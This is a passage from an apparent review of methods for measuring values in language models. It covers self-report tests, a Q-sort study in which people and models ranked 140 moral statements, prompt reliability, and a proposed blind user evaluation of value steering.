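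The instrument removes the objection that human concepts don't fit models, but the gap between answers and behaviour remains. Self-description is the more likely cause. Lin cites a test by Ma and others that doesn't ask models to describe themselves. It measures whether they associate 5,000 neutral words with positive or negative feeling, and its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of the text they wrote. Sentiment is much simpler than a value, but the result suggests that tests designed for models can predict behaviour.

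The judges' column is the most worrying for steering. On responsiveness, the models' self-reports agreed much better with the judges' ratings than with those of people who rated the same kind of replies. A researcher who checks a questionnaire against a language model's ratings could therefore find agreement that wouldn't appear with human raters. This result comes from a single test with a p-value of 0.04, so it needs repeating. The study also compares different models, so it doesn't rule out that steering one model could change its self-report and behaviour together.

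A user can ask for fewer disclaimers or refusals, but these are preferences about an assistant and may not match the user's own traits. Someone who talks very little may still want long answers. The five factors also give users no way to express that tradition matters more to them than success.

### Ranking the same statements

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a Q-sort, in which people and models put the same 140 moral statements in order of priority. The statements were based mainly on Schwartz's 19 values. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted them into nine columns, from −4 to +4, with fixed sizes that rose from 8 statements at each end to 28 in the middle. The models ranked all 140 statements, and a program divided each ranking into the same columns.

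Because every sort contains the same column scores, two whole orderings are easy to compare. If dᵢ is the difference between the columns in which two respondents put statement i, their correlation is

r = 1 − Σdᵢ² / 1280

where 1280 is twice the sum of the squared column scores. Suppose two people agree on everything except that one has swapped a statement at +4 with one at −4. The squared differences add up to 64 + 64 = 128, so r is 0.9.

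Factor analysis of the correlations between people gave three viewpoints, which the researchers call empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (8), and liberty and accountability (5). Leaving out any one participant barely changed them. The viewpoints describe this sample well, but they aren't norms for a wider population.

Twelve models then sorted the statements ten times at each of two temperatures. Zheng and colleagues compared the structure in each model's sorts with that in the human ones, and the best match was 0.37 out of 1. This figure is hard to interpret because the human structure comes from differences between people, while the model's comes from differences between runs of the same prompt. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking every time, which left no structure to compare. A model could do this by copying the list if the statements always came in the same order.

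The models' orderings also bore little direct resemblance to people's. The correlation between a model's average sort and the closest human viewpoint had a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. But in Rozen and colleagues' study, many models ranked the 19 values much as people do. The results may differ because averages over several items hide disagreement about particular statements, or just because models are bad at ranking 140 statements at once.

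One small check supports the second explanation. When the researchers reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its new ordering correlated with the old one at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. Lin's *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats agreement between equivalent prompts as a form of reliability. A reliability of 0.10 would limit the score's correlation with any other measure to about 0.32 (the square root of 0.10), so even a model with the same priorities as people would look unlike them on this measure.

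The Q-sort has the usual strengths and limits of forced choice, and it still measures stated priorities, which may not match a model's behaviour.

But the Q-sort is probably the best of the three for letting a person state a target. Users can read the top eight and bottom eight statements and say whether the list describes them. Sorting also requires them to make the trade-offs themselves, which a high score for "benevolence" doesn't. Sorting 140 statements takes patience, and a shorter set would need its own validation.

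### Letting the user judge the result

The user and the model can take different tests. A user could sort statements to set the target, and the researcher could then steer the model toward that target and have it answer new questions. The user would rate each reply with Value Portrait's question, "How similar is this response to your own thoughts?", without knowing which replies came from the steered model.

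The comparison should include replies steered towards a different user's priorities, because steering might raise ratings simply by making replies more pleasant for everyone. If people consistently prefer the replies steered towards their own priorities, the steering target reflects something they recognise, whether or not the model has any values.
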